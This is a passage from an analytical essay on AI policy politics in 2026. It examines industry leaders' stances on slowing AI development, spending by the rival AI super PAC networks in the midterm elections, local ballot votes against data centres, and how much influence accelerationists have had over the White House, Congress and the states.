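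Experts' views also vary by employer. In Pew's survey, about 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with about 40 per cent of experts at private companies. Those at companies may know more about their employers' precautions, find it harder to think badly of the people who pay them, or have taken the job because they already trusted the industry.

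Each side accuses the other of acting out of self-interest. When Amodei's essay appeared, a writer for The Conversation asked whether the laboratories wanted a safety pause or a strategic retreat, in an article EconoTimes reprinted as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Andreessen had voiced the same suspicion earlier, in his comparison with bootleggers. Many people outside the industry share it. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey, 350 experts, mostly in foreign policy, named the capture of governments by AI laboratories as one of their main concerns.

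| Chief executive | Position in autumn 2026 | What a slowdown might do for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Coordinated slowdown | Could protect its lead, but would delay new products |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slower than possible, with more cooperation between companies | Could protect its lead, but would delay new products |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against a coordinated slowdown | Could keep it behind its rivals for longer |
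| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | "As fast as we can" | Would probably reduce demand for its chips |

All four positions are consistent with the interests in the table, which is why it is tempting to attribute them to self-interest. Meta was not among the top five answers when Cerebral Valley attendees guessed whose model would lead a web development ranking at the end of 2026. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the competing AI companies and profits whichever one wins.

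Whether a leading laboratory gains from a slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If every company works at half speed, the rival will need six months to reach the leader's current position, so the lead lasts twice as long. If there is instead a ceiling that no company may pass, the leader has to stop when it reaches the ceiling, and the rival catches up three months later. A ceiling should hurt the leading companies most, though they could still benefit if they helped to write rules that suited their own methods.

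When Anthropic said in 2026 that AI systems might soon begin to improve themselves, the warning also advertised its systems to customers and investors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about the claim. Those doubts are a reason to ask for evidence, but a company that really had found such a danger would have to give much the same warning.

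OpenAI's critics can point out that it opposed California's testing bill in 2024 but now says it wants mandatory national safety requirements. It may have become more worried as its models improved, or it may prefer national rules that it can help to shape. Anthropic's leaders have been more consistent. They left OpenAI in 2021, when they had no product and no lead to protect, and Anthropic has presented itself as the safer choice ever since. That reputation now helps it sell its models, so it has become hard to tell whether its leaders are acting from conviction or commercial interest.

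Statements that could hurt the speaker's interests are better evidence of belief. Coxon gave up his job at one of the world's most valuable startups. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the July letter although his company is well behind the leaders and might stay there if everyone slowed down. Huang's remark that companies should pause if they felt out of control is better evidence of his views than his advice to go as fast as possible, because only the remark about pausing could have cost Nvidia sales.

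Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed and commented that AI was progressing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for". Less than two months later, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Their positions don't strictly contradict each other, since Zhao asked only for the means to slow down, but Zuckerberg's evidently doesn't represent the views of all his senior researchers.

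## Money, office and votes

A small minority can get its way if it has enough money or the right allies in government. Accelerationists had both on 3 November 2026, when Americans elected a new Congress and many governors and voted on dozens of local measures on data centres.

### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025 a group of investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Joe Lonsdale, the investor who interviewed Verdon, contributed too. By April 2026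 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026); Andreessen's and Horowitz's gifts make up more than a third of that total.

The founders of Leading the Future modeled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, which made many other politicians afraid to regulate crypto, according to the magazine The Argument. Some people have worked for both the crypto and AI industries. Josh Vlasto, a long-time adviser to Fairshake, helps to lead Leading the Future, and Chris Lehane, who is now at OpenAI, helped to set up Fairshake, according to the writer Molly White.

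A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to push for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave $20 million to an affiliated non-profit, Public First Action, on condition that none of the money go to elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because a gift for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First Action does not publish a list of those donors.

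Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so it can help friendly candidates in either party. Their policies also differ less than their quarrel suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) notes that both accept some rules, such as protections for children online. Vlasto denied that Leading the Future opposes all state laws, and said it supports New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most capable models. But it backed the act only after Governor Kathy Hochul had weakened its reporting requirements and penalties. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said that pre-empting state laws would be natural if Congress first passed a comprehensive law.

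Leading the Future's programme is milder than Andreessen's manifesto. A candidate could take the group's money without being an accelerationist, and voters who reject that candidate may have no view on how fast AI should develop.

### How much they spent

Reports of the AI industry's election spending range from $44 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. The $250 million figure, from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry. That leaves about $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats that Stan took from White's online tracker.

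Other high figures count donors' contributions. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached $185 million this way. The low figures are early or partial counts.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs, whole election cycle | White |
| More than $200 million | Money the two AI networks said they had raised by about the end of June | CNBC |
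| $185 million | Money AI companies and investors had put in | *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats, whole cycle | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two AI networks in the primaries | Sledge |
| $44 million | Spending by the two AI networks up to the end of June | CNBC |

Counting crypto and AI spending together also obscures which industry lost. By the morning after the election, White had counted $74.7 million that the two industries spent on the losing side of competitive races. Most of that was the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio in 2026 to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, in a race Brown won.

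Leading the Future spent about $24 million on primaries up to the end of June and about $10 million on the general election. This was at least two fifths of all AI-related election spending. Between 1 and 8 per cent of Americans want AI to go faster, and between a fifth and a quarter prefer light regulation to stricter oversight. The network's share of the spending was therefore much larger than the share of Americans who hold either view.

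Accelerationism's opponents are also a small group with rich donors, and for much of the year they spent more. By late June, groups that wanted stronger safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million from Leading the Future and its allies, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Unlike accelerationists, these groups hold views that most voters share.

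Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. That and its spending on candidates total far less than the $140 million it announced. Affiliates presumably spent some of the difference on general advertising, and donors may not have paid everything they promised. Outsiders cannot trace all of the money, because the network sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation.

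### The fight over Alex Bores

More than a quarter of the AI money went to one Democratic primary, in New York's 12th District in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act and pushed for a stricter version than the one Hochul signed. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. Estimates of Public First's spending in support of him range from $13 million to $15 million, and other groups that favour AI safety brought the total on his side to about $19 million.

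Bores came a close second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Nobody knows how many votes the adverts changed. In March each network gave the newsletter Transformer a poll showing its own side making progress, and Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* concluded that the effect was still unclear. Lasher was the favourite in any case, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Even if the $8 million that Leading the Future spent caused Bores's defeat, he lost to another supporter of AI regulation.

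The network may have cared more about how other politicians would react. White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would not have much effect on AI law, and that these groups spend mainly to send a message to other candidates, as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported. But the message was confusing, because a legislator could conclude either that sponsoring an AI law is politically dangerous or that it is safe as long as somebody else is better known for it. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

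Leading the Future did not celebrate. A news story reposted by Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, describes Leading the Future's spokespeople as "strangely silent", and a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy thought it unlikely to attack another candidate this way. In Utah, the Republican Fiefia won on the same day despite White House pressure over an AI bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

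The threat of attack spending may have deterred some legislators from introducing bills after they saw what happened to Bores, and election results would not show this. The Fairshake model worked in 2024 partly because few voters cared about crypto and nobody with similar funds was defending its critics. In AI, by contrast, when one network attacks a politician, that politician can expect millions of dollars from the other.

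### What happened in November

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive race in the general election. It supported the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline." Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million. White counted just under $4.1 million the morning after the election, perhaps because some late filings were missing.

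White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gave results for each competitive race called by then. These are the ones in which AI groups had spent money, with crypto's spending left out:

| Race | AI group | What it paid for | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | Support for Darline Graham (R) | $4.1–4.8 million | She lost |
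| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Support for Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | He lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | Support for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | $960,000 | He lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Support for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | She lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | Support for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | $509,000 | She lost in November |
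| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | Support for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | She lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future and possibly others | Support for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | He lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Support for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | $263,000 | He won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | Opposition to Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | He lost |

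Seven of the eight Republicans whom AI groups supported in these races lost, including one of Public First's two. Republicans lost almost everywhere that was competitive, so these losses are not good evidence that AI money hurt the candidates. Democrats won control of Congress and gained Senate seats in Texas, where White lists only crypto spending, and in Kansas, where AI groups spent very little. The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026), a memo by a group that recruits Democratic candidates, says that its candidate in Kansas did 21 points better than the party had in 2024 and its candidate in Texas 25 points better. The group chose its best results to promote, but a national swing of even half that size would explain the losses in the table without any effect from AI.

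Most of Leading the Future's other general-election money went to safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. That may be right, but a group that wants goodwill in Congress has good reason to support likely winners even when the public likes its product.

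This strategy also produces an impressive record. By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates whom Leading the Future had supported and whose primaries were over had won them. If each had a 95 per cent chance of winning anyway, the network could expect

0.95 × 26 = 24.7 wins

without changing a single vote. Fairshake's results in 2026 show how much such a record can hide. According to White, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

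Even a seat that is safe in November can be open in the primary, and money probably has the most influence there. Few people vote, the candidates are little known, and the winner will almost certainly go to Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober's primary campaign in Texas, nearly half of all the advertising on his behalf. He won the nomination. A few members who owe their seats partly to the network could be worth more to it than a close Senate race. But its candidates also lost some primaries. The AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in Illinois that March, according to Fortune (2026).

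The two networks interpreted their results very differently. When Leading the Future expanded into more Republican races, it presented its primary victories as early proof that its approach worked, Fox News reported. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That overstates Public First's success, because it had lost the most expensive race of the year and had supported Republicans who were defeated. Sam Altman's opinion is more telling, because the president of his company, OpenAI, is one of Leading the Future's main donors. In October, before the results were in, he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

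### Adverts that left out AI

The networks mostly didn't ask voters to support acceleration, which limits the elections as evidence of voters' views on it. One advert for Gober in Texas praised him as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* found no techno-optimism in the year's campaigns.

The people who design such adverts test what persuades voters, so the omission of AI suggests that they did not expect the case for it to win votes. This does not prove that they expected it to lose votes, because crypto groups also left crypto out of their adverts even though most voters have no strong feelings about it.

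There was at least one exception. In Kansas, the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, bought an advert that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. The group's candidate lost, but the advert is unlikely to have had much to do with the result, because there was so little AI money in the race.

### Votes on data centres

Voters had a direct say on data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted against extra reviews for industrial projects. Other outlets' counts ranged from "nearly 40" to the 45 in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at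 US midterm elections*, but nobody disputes that data centres lost most of the votes. The number of measures had grown quickly since the spring, when Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters overall rejected data centre development. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80 per cent said the city council should not approve data centres for AI, and in Chouteau Township the figure was 83 per cent. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) notes that several of the Illinois votes were only advisory, so councils there may still approve projects.

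These votes are not a representative sample of the country, because more than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials, and people seldom organise a vote unless someone plans to build nearby. Still, the result is close to the Annenberg survey that summer, in which 81 per cent of adults who took a side opposed new data centres in their area.

Voters' objections are harder to identify. Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up their utility bills. Voters also complained about water, noise, pollution and land, and Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control. Four Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Anyone who objected to AI itself would have little reason to exempt smaller ones, which can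 also run AI.

In a commentary for Fortune's *U.S. midterm elections* section, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued instead that voters want a pause on AI itself and that the elections weren't really about data centres. Polls show that most Americans want slower AI development, so many who voted against data centres probably agree with him. But someone who loves ChatGPT could have voted the same way because they expected a higher electricity bill.

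Miller also mentions a national poll taken just after the election, in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Earlier in the year, AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in the survey by Blue Rose Research, although no other issue had gained as much importance. AI may have become more important to voters by November, but the questions also differ, because a person can call many issues a major factor but rank only one first.

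These votes set accelerationists back somewhat whatever the motives behind them, because AI companies need places to build data centers. Forty towns can't slow AI much by themselves, since developers can build elsewhere. The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia could slow it considerably more, because they promised to pause or slow construction statewide.

### Access and laws

Accelerationists did much better with the president than with voters. The table sets their main successes and failures since 2024 side by side.

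| Where | What accelerationists got | What they failed to get or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Senior posts for Sacks and Krishnan, a plan to cut federal rules, an order against state AI laws | Government testing of new models, and restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026 |
| Congress | No broad federal law on AI safety | Pre-emption of state laws, despite several attempts |
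| States | A veto of California's SB 1047, a weaker RAISE Act, a federal lawsuit against Colorado's AI law | Safety laws for frontier developers in both California and New York |
| Elections | Many nominations in safe seats, and the defeat of Bores | A friendly Congress, and the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia |
| Local votes | Harwood, North Dakota | The other 40 data centre measures |

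Most of the accelerationists' successes have come from stopping something or persuading one person, such as a governor who can veto a bill or a president who can sign an order. To override state laws permanently, they need majorities in both chambers of Congress, and usually 60 of the 100 senators. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill, although Republicans controlled the chamber. A year later Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but his party had still not done so.

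Influence that depends on one person can also be lost quickly. By July 2026 Sacks and Krishnan had both left the posts in which they had shaped AI policy. Sacks kept some influence for a while, and two months after stepping down he reportedly helped delay the order on AI testing. The next president could withdraw Trump's orders on the first day in office, whereas a law would last until Congress repealed it.

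Accelerationists' effect on Trump's policy is also uncertain. He has cut regulation in many industries, and would probably have dropped much of President Biden's AI policy without their advice. The order on AI testing is better evidence of their influence, because he had a reason to disagree with them. Its accelerationist opponents won a short delay and milder terms, but Trump still signed it, and within weeks his officials had restricted two companies' models.

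"Few but powerful" therefore describes accelerationists in the White House in 2025 fairly well, but it describes their position in Congress poorly. They have also benefited because Congress passes few laws of any kind. Rogelberg notes that a slow-moving Congress suits Leading the Future, because frontier developers face no broad federal safety law in the meantime. But it also leaves the states free to write their own safety laws, which the network was set up to prevent.

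The outgoing Congress sits until January 2027, so Republicans have a few weeks to try again to pass pre-emption. After that, they will need Democratic votes, and technology executives may have to defend their companies before hostile committees. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said they would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC in July that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". Neither he nor Carson ruled out replacing state laws with federal rules. In April, when accelerationists' allies still controlled both chambers, Leicht urged them to offer a similar bargain, in which a federal law would set real safety requirements in return for a single national standard.
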